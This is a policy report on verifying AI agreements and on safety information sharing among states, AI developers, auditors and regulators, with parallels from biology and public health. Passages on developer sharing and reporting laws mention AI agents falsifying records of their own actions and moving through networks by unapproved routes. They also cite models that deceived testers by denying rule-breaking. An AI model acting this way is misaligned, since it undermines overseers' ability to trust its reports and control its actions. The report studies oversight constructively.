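Compliance with the biological ban has been much harder to verify. The US State Department has said for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies this and has accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, which the United States denies. In November 2022, the Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation. The treaty has no inspection system that could settle either accusation.

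The treaty also does not make states learn from accidents. Other countries that worked with anthrax could have checked their own filters and alarms if they had known how the leak at Sverdlovsk happened, but the Soviet Union could not explain the failure without admitting what the plant was for.

A protocol with little information sharing can therefore establish that an activity is wrong and discourage parties that were not strongly tempted by it, but it is less likely to restrain a party that wants to cheat. AI developers would probably be more tempted, because they can profit from skipping a safety test without ever revealing that they skipped it.

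### Reporting an outbreak within 24 hours

Governments have accepted stricter duties to warn each other about natural outbreaks. The International Health Regulations, which 196 countries have joined, require a government to assess an urgent report within 48 hours of learning of it. The government answers four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
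- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. The rule applies to suspected dangers as well as proven ones, so a government does not have to wait until it understands the disease. But the deadline does not help if a local official never reports the outbreak to the national government.

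The fourth question also shows why governments may prefer to say nothing. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days, although the variant had already reached Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its good science.

Suppose an early report would stop an outbreak but lead other countries to impose restrictions that cost the reporting country $100 million in lost trade and tourism. If the government stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the disease spreads and costs the country $200 million, an expected loss of $60 million. Silence is cheaper for that government, even if a wider outbreak would cost everyone else billions. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that outsiders discover the outbreak and impose the same restrictions, too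 late to stop it. The expected cost of silence then rises to $110 million, and reporting becomes cheaper.

The regulations therefore let the WHO use sources other than governments. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO asked China about it the next day, and China replied on 3 January, although the rules call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The regulations set no penalty for a late reply. Under them, the WHO generally keeps a notification confidential until, for example, it has confirmed international spread or other countries need to act at once.

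### Pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

A notification alerts other countries to a disease, but laboratories also need samples of the pathogen or its genetic sequence to make tests and vaccines. The countries that provide the samples or sequences may not be able to afford those tests and vaccines. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. In 2011 governments agreed on a system for pandemic flu in which manufacturers that receive samples promise vaccines or other help in return.

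The Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted at the WHO on 20 May 2025, would extend this bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex on *pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

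WHO member states missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for agreeing on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and binding contracts, but they differ on who may hold samples and sequences and when users must start giving something in return. Developed countries want anonymous access to sequences, according to *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times). Developing countries object that they could not then tell which company had used their data, and so could not claim a share of the vaccines.

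WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments aimed to finish the annex by May 2027, after another round of talks in November 2026. The dispute shows that a duty to share can fail over fairness even when the information is not secret. A country has less reason to warn others about an outbreak if it expects them to profit from the warning.

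### The bird flu papers of 2011

Research meant to prevent a pandemic can also create a hazard. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States studied whether H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, could become more contagious. Both found that it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, and they sent their results to Science and Nature. The findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, but they might also help someone create one.

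In December 2011, an advisory board to the US government recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists who needed the details would get them separately. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted about a year.

Partial publication was hard to carry out because nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the missing details or for keeping them secret. Export and freedom-of-information laws made such a system harder to set up. The researchers revised their papers to explain the risks and benefits more clearly. In February, most experts at a WHO meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the American board reviewed the revised papers and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.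 The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and he obtained one in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

This settled what would happen to the two papers, but scientists still disagreed about whether publishing them was safe. The board made its second decision partly because there was no workable option between publishing everything and withholding the details from people who could use them. The dispute also began only after the teams had finished the experiments and described them to colleagues. In March 2012, the US government told its agencies to review risky research on certain pathogens while it was in progress, so that scientists and funders could agree on what to disclose before a paper was ready to publish.

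## How AI rules could be checked without exposing models

Inspectors at a chemical plant can use software that checks a sample for banned substances and hides its other contents. Some researchers hope to check AI development in a similar way. Suppose the United States and China agree that anyone training a model must declare the run if it uses more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications). This was the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

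To check this rule, each state needs to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, and whether they are being used to train new models or for other work, such as answering customers' questions. It does not need to see the other's model weights, training data or algorithms.

Inspectors can also rule out a secret run above the threshold without accounting for every chip. In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for more than 6.1 million of them, too few remain for such a run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this *compute accounting*. It becomes harder over longer periods. To rule out a run that lasted a year, inspectors would have to confirm 92% of the chip-days instead of 68%.

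In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, check that declared models meet the rules, account for the computing in known data centres, and make sure that there are no hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until research has advanced substantially.

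Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort if governments pay for the work. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many sites and that algorithms will improve quickly.

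Proposals differ widely in detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements and notes that a single plan can list up to a hundred measures. The table covers the main methods.

| Method | What it can show | What it reveals | What the other side must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power readings | That a large data centre exists and is busy | Its location and size | Its own analysts, and any meters on site | Available, but imprecise |
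| Chip inventories | The most computing a state could do | The location and number of chips | The inspectors and the makers' sales records | Available |
| Signed records from chips | Which software ran, and for how long | The timing and scale of the work | The chip's designer and factory | In use for cloud security, too weak for a treaty |
| Separate monitoring devices | That the records match the data that passed | How busy the network is | Its own device and the guards on site | Designs and early prototypes |
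| Recomputed samples | That declared work happened as described | Little beyond the verdict, if the computers are secure | The computers that repeat the work | Early prototypes |
| Tests in protected hardware | How a particular model scored | The score | The hardware's maker | On sale, but too weak for a treaty |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated calculation is correct | The statement, often including the model's structure | The mathematics and the software | Too slow for whole frontier runs |
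| Whistleblower programmes | That somebody has seen a violation | Whatever that person passes on | The person who reports | Available |

### Finding the chips

A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, the power lines and the cooling equipment. Harack and colleagues expect such monitoring to show broadly what a state is doing, such as how much it is investing in computing and power. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification, because the images are less robust.

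A meter inside the data centre is more precise, but the host has to allow it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips and found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing could be hidden. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the kind of work and on how precisely it stores numbers, so inspectors who can check both separately can narrow their estimate.

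Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart, in a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest that inspectors visit each data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies are involved in making advanced chips. If several sites can work together on one training run, inspectors may have to visit fairly small ones too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use.

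A chip inventory sets an upper limit on how much computation a state can do. In a year, 100,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for 12 runs at the threshold, but counting the chips does not show whether any of those runs took place. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace.

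New chips could also report roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This check requires no visit to the site and need not reveal the exact building, which matters if the chips belong to an intelligence agency. But it works only if nobody can extract the key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against that first.

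### Recording what the chips do

An *attestation* is a signed statement by hardware or software about what it has run. For the sample rule, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that it is loading approved software.
3. During a run, it counts operations and regularly records a *hash* of the model. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct a model from it.
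4. The chip signs the record, and inspectors check the signature.

Inspectors can then add up the operations without seeing the model. Cloud companies already use attestation to protect customers' data, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that these systems are still far from able to resist a hostile state with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing.

Baker and colleagues think features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but these features also require the most trust in suppliers. China would have to trust records from chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have to trust records from Huawei's chips. In June 2026, Cankaya argued in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rivals should stop looking for a chip that both can trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades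 trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty would accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes separate monitoring devices instead. The inspecting state supplies a simple device that reads the data passing in and out of a group of AI servers and sends out only hashes of that data. A fused glass fibre splits the device's signal so that both states receive the same hashes. The host also calculates the hashes from its own copy of the data, so it would notice if the device sent anything else. Each state trusts its own electronics, and the two states jointly examine only simple parts such as the splitter.

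The hashes commit the host to a record it cannot change later, but they do not show whether the work was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which presents a related design, describes its output as raw evidence for later checks and does not address undeclared chips. Cankaya's system would also need guards and sensors to ensure that no data bypasses the device. Cankaya has asked engineers and security experts to find mistakes in the proposal, which is still a working draft, but few people work on such problems. About 40 people attended a workshop on AI treaty verification that Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first of its kind. A broader meeting, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), drew more than 100 in May.

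Another type of device could also block forbidden work, such as a training run that continues although the model has not passed a required test. Ammann, who helped develop the idea, proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to do this. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But whoever controlled the processors could switch off another country's AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse therefore propose publishing the design and requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules.

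States could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry written answers to customers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. One group working alone would need 62 years to do 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, so the inspection would reveal very little. However, the host could not use those chips for large training runs that the agreement allows.

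### Repeating samples of the work

Once the host has committed to a record, inspectors can choose parts of it at random and have a computer repeat the calculations recorded there. In Cankaya's design, the host feeds the original data into a sealed set of computers on its own premises, some supplied by each side. The computers repeat the calculation, and the result leaves the sealed set only if both sides' computers agree.

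The number of checks needed for a given chance of detection depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and each check of a false record exposes it, *n* random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a host that falsifies 1% of its records. In the sample case, a secret run disguised as customer service would use about 8% of a year's chip-days, so 40 checks would have a 96% chance of finding it.

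Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds off each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. Chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest host's result may not match the repeated calculation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding if the host records a few facts, such as how many requests the chip handled together. The software is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not yet made it fast.

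Both states would have to trust the sealed computers with the data. Harack and colleagues want the states to build a data centre together for this purpose, while Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a prototype for training records that reveals little to the verifier apart from the model's full starting state. This hardly matters for a new model, which usually starts as random numbers, but a company improving an existing model would have to reveal that whole model to the verifier.

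### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the warhead comparison method, a developer could prove a claim about its data without giving anyone else's computer access to the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that a developer carried out each training step correctly, and proofs that the training or the finished model has some property.

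The sample rule needs a proof of the training steps, because the number of steps and the size of the model determine the number of operations. A proof about the finished model takes less computing to produce, but it doesn't cover those steps. With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, a developer can prove that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor, but the score is little evidence of how much computing the developer used in training. The developer also has to declare the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, which may be a trade secret.

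The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) correctly. The processing should take well under a second, so the proof took more than a thousand times as long. If a proof of training were a thousand times slower than training, proving the whole sample run would take 100,000 chips 79 years.

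Sampling makes proofs much more practical. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip could produce 300 in less than three days, though proofs for frontier models would take longer. Researchers can also save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but detects only whether a company used a model that behaves substantially differently from the one it promised.

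*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives the most optimistic forecast. It estimates that a usable proof of concept for frontier training could be ready in about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%, whereas custom chips for verification would take six to ten years. The system is still only a design, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The system would also hide the model's architecture, but part of its evidence would come from observing the network between the chips, so it would not rest on mathematics alone.

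### Tests inside protected hardware

Sometimes a developer wants to keep its model secret, and a tester wants to keep the test secret so the developer can't train the model to answer the questions. *Protected hardware*, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, could keep both secret. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions into a sealed part of a computer, which runs only software that both have approved and releases only the score.

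Companies already sell such hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs language models on it and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Attestation could also show that the company sells the same model it tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm this. If the hardware signed a hash of the model during the test and again in everyday use, a customer could compare the two hashes without seeing the weights.

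A newer prototype, described in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), limits how much such a check can reveal. An AI auditor runs inside protected hardware and reads private files. An outsider may ask it up to 40 questions, and it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice between four answers carries at most 2 bits of information, so a session reveals no more than 80 bits, about as much as ten letters of text. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take 200 billion sessions.

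Rowstron tried the system on the software behind 21 computer science papers, and it could tell the correct software from software that belonged to a different paper. The trial did not involve frontier models or a hostile state. The prototype also sent some of the private material to an outside company's AI model, so the owner would have to trust that company. Even if the system limits how many bits it reveals, those bits could still do serious damage. If the question is whether a model can break into power stations, a single "true" may be the most valuable thing a rival could learn.

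### Reports from staff

A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might report it. Suppose 200 employees know about an undeclared training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. These chances would be lower if the decisions were linked, and they probably are, since a government that frightens one employee is likely to frighten the others. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

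States would have to protect people who report violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an unofficial draft treaty, suggests that governments may need a further agreement to legally recognise AI whistleblowers as victims of persecution. The reporting channel also has to protect the employer's legitimate secrets, since an engineer who knows about a violation may also know the model's design. Baker and colleagues therefore favour confidential programmes with a narrow scope.

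Employees can also report things that computing records may not show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of research, including whistleblower channels. It also explains why tests of AI models cannot provide definitive evidence.

### What rivals would still have to tell each other

These cryptographic methods can hide a model's contents, but they do not remove the need to share information. The two states first have to agree on what they are counting. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later improves it with another 5 × 10^25, one state may count two runs below the threshold and the other a single run above it. They also have to decide whether less precise operations count the same as more precise ones. To settle such questions sensibly, each state has to tell the other something about how its developers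 work.

Next, each state has to declare its chips. A cryptographic proof can show that every record from 100,000 declared chips is correct, but not that the state has no others. If it had another 20,000, those chips could complete the sample run in 145 days. Inspectors need an inventory, sales records or intelligence to rule out undeclared chips.

Both states also have to study the checking equipment, agree on where to install it and decide what happens when it raises an alarm. If it makes a million checks a day and wrongly reports a problem in one of every 100,000, it will produce ten false alarms a day. Cankaya suggests that the states agree in advance on how to investigate alarms, with the host revealing more at each step until both sides know whether the cause was an error or a violation. After a false alarm, an honest host may therefore have to disclose more than it would in normal operation.

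Some information gets out even when everything works. The declaration reveals that a large run has begun and usually shows its approximate size, which Daley's proposed filter could not hide. A rival could also get one bit of information out by making its monitoring device fail deliberately. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate.

The draft treaty's technical body would give the two main rivals, the United States and China, every declaration, inspection result and piece of monitoring data it received or produced, unfiltered. The draft aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, so it needs stronger assurance than a rule about declaring large training runs would. Still, it suggests that people who take verification very seriously do not expect an automated confirmation of compliance alone to satisfy either government.

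Governments could start sharing some safety information before any of this equipment exists. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, provided that the state sharing the knowledge can tolerate the risk that it will be misused.

### Rules about quantity and rules about quality

A machine can calculate whether a developer has complied with a rule about quantity, such as the limit of 10^26 operations. But if the rule is about quality, such as "developers must test their models adequately", someone has to look at the tests and judge whether they are good enough.

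Developer B in the earlier hacking example could have proved, without revealing its model, that the model solved 40 of 100 tasks. The proof would have been valid even though the same model solved 58 with a better method, which put it above the limit of 50. Only someone who understood how B ran the test, and knew of a better method, could have seen the problem.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines a similar difficulty with confidential data. An AI system might use an employee's private information to assess whether the employee is fit for work. Ideally, the employer would get proof that the assessment is right without seeing the information. But the assessment also depends on a doctor's judgement, which is not a fixed calculation that a computer can repeat.

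How much access to a model an auditor needs depends on what is being checked. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's inner workings. More queries and larger auditors helped most in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the inner workings was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. A little of this access made the greatest difference in detecting lies by four large language models.

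A developer that wants to protect its model might therefore let an auditor ask more questions instead of giving it more access. But this substitution worked worst in the task where the developer might be cheating, the case rival states worry about most. The first two tasks used only small models, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

States can reduce the problem by replacing a qualitative rule with a set of tests and a passing score, which protected hardware could apply without revealing the model. Experts from both sides would still have to make judgements, but they would do so earlier, when they compared tests and explained why they considered some too easy. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI is at an early stage, so the experts would have to keep revising the tests as they learned from failures.

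Even the threshold in the sample rule depends on a judgement about quality, namely that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are the ones worth watching. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and would not have to declare it. Inspectors might count every operation correctly and still miss a dangerous model. To know when to lower the threshold, governments would need evidence of what models of different sizes can do, and much of that evidence is in the developers' own test results.

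## What AI developers tell each other, auditors and regulators

AI developers hold most of the evidence that governments need to keep safety rules up to date. They share some of it with one another, show some to outside evaluators and must report some to the authorities. These channels help in different ways to change behaviour, check compliance and learn from failures, but developers still have no reliable way to warn each other.

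### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories, which only members may receive:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with.
- Threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate models, and how.
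- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or the ability to act autonomously.

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It also tested briefings on material that members had already published. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

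Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. In May 2026, the Forum listed nine permitted uses, including improving tests, safeguards and monitoring. For example, a company that hears about a jailbreak may generate artificial examples of it and train its own model to refuse them. Restricting use can protect a document or a data set, but it works less well for an idea. Managers who learn that a rival's model can find flaws in live systems can't forget this when they decide what to build next.

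The Forum said that information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. A detailed example might help attackers, but the Forum could safely publish how many warnings members had sent, how many members had sent any, and how long repairs took. The airlines' data pool, ASIAS, has published how many airlines and flight records it covers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details even about how the Forum's sharing works.

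The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, but Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public notice, about two months after OpenAI staff first noticed similar behaviour. The agreement's categories may be part of the problem, because they cover weaknesses in models and attacks on models, and a member could reasonably doubt whether an open connection in a testing firm's network counted.

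The agreement is meant to help members learn from each other. It doesn't oblige them to run tests or hold back a model. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that reports nothing may have found nothing or may have chosen not to share what it found. The agreement also leaves out developers whose models may have the same flaws, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Forum wants to admit other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

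### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards for the tests, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. A developer may train its models, deliberately or not, to do well on its own tests, so a rival's tests can reveal problems that its own tests miss.

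Mint reported that in the companies' tests, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. OpenAI also reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, whereas its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company chose its own tests, so the results don't rank the two companies, but each can use them to decide which problems to investigate.

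In September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding deal that would bar them from keeping each other's data. Without that ban, a company testing its rival's model could collect the model's answers and use them to train its own. The companies had not yet signed the deal when The Information reported on the talks.

Such a deal would let each company check for itself how the other's products behave. It would not cover models still in development, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have kept to public models in 2025 because they feared attention from competition regulators, though commercial secrecy would also be reason enough. Testing a model also doesn't show whether its developer acts on alarms, which OpenAI failed to do in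 June.

### Evaluators and auditors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access to a company's systems, including unreleased models, as its employees have. The evaluators would examine how the models behave and how the company responds to serious safety problems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. Such evaluations would go well beyond METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not cover OpenAI's response.

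The same month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

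The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would set up a stricter arrangement. It would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed assessor to judge whether the framework is adequate. For example, a company that promised to run one hacking test a year and did so would pass the audit, but the assessor could object that one test is too few.

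The assessor would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. The company would then publish a redacted version within 30 days. However, the company would choose its own licensed assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please it. The bill would also protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

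Audits can replace some of the information that rival developers would otherwise share with each other. A developer that wants to know whether a competitor is careful doesn't need the competitor's test logs if it trusts an auditor who has read them. But it does need to see the auditor's conclusion, and the Accord sets no deadline for publishing one.

How much developers learn from each other's failures depends largely on whether their auditors may talk to each other. Suppose six developers have the same hidden flaw, and any one auditor has a 30% chance of noticing it in a year. If all six hire the same auditor, and it may warn every client, there is a 30% chance that they all hear of the flaw. If they hire three auditors who don't share findings with each other, each developer still has a 30% chance of hearing of it. If the three auditors work independently but warn each other, the chance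 that all six developers hear rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Auditors could do this without naming the company where they found the flaw, although with only six clients the others might guess.

Confidentiality rules could stop auditors from passing on warnings. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could forbid its yearly auditor to copy documents or take notes. This protects trade secrets, but the law would also need to let auditors share warnings that don't reveal them. Relying on auditors is also slow in an emergency. Irregular was able to warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic because it had run the faulty tests itself, but an auditor who visits twice a year might not hear of such a fault for months.

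### What developers must report by law

Reporting laws reach companies that would not volunteer information. The table compares two state laws, the European Union's code and the proposed federal law.

| | Status in December 2026 | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
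| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Commerce Department | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |

In California, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. New York's shorter general deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The EU code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights,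 property or the environment.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified records of their own actions during a test of hacking. Because the test was not designed to provoke deception, a lawyer could argue that the rule applied, but OpenAI could reply that small falsifications did not make a catastrophe more likely.

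The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control, but it doesn't define "loss of control". If the phrase covers agents that move through a company's network by an unapproved route, OpenAI might have had until 30 June 2026 to report, based on the alert of 27 June. If OpenAI first had reason to believe it had an incident when it found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI told the public voluntarily on 21 July.

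When the countdown starts can also matter. New York's 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the countdown begins when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a formal conclusion.

Officials mostly keep these reports confidential. California exempts them from its public records law. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Under the FRONTIER Act, the only people who could read the reports would be Commerce Department staff with a specific need and state attorneys general who choose to receive them.

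None of these laws gives other developers a right to be warned. California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, without names. The Commerce Department would send a similar summary to Congress and the president from 2028, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or safeguards. An engineer would learn almost nothing from a line such as "two cases of loss of control", and it might arrive a year late. Officials could still choose to warn the other companies, but the American nuclear regulator failed to do so after Davis-Besse.

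The reports may also contain too little information to be worth passing on. According to IRMI, New York requires only the same few facts as California. The Commerce Department could use regulation to ask for the cause and the repair as well, which would give it useful information to send to other developers.

Reporting laws do more to change behaviour through their rules on published safety policies than through the reports they require. Large developers in California must follow the framework they publish and may not mislead the public about it, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. Competitors can also read the framework. But each developer writes its own, and can make compliance easier by promising little. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

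The bill would also override state laws such as California's and New York's, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It is unlikely to become law soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and their plans for AI are not yet clear.

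### When antitrust law stands in the way

Competitors that talk to each other risk breaking antitrust law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The table applies this to AI, drawing on Felstead's two articles and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The outcome of a real case would depend on its details.

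| What competitors do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share the technical details of a jailbreak or an attack | Low |
| Test each other's models | Usually low, because the rule of reason applies |
| Discuss planned capabilities, training budgets or release dates | Higher, because these affect how they compete |
| Agree to pause development or delay a release | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
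| Agree on a minimum price for safer models | Very high, because it is price fixing |

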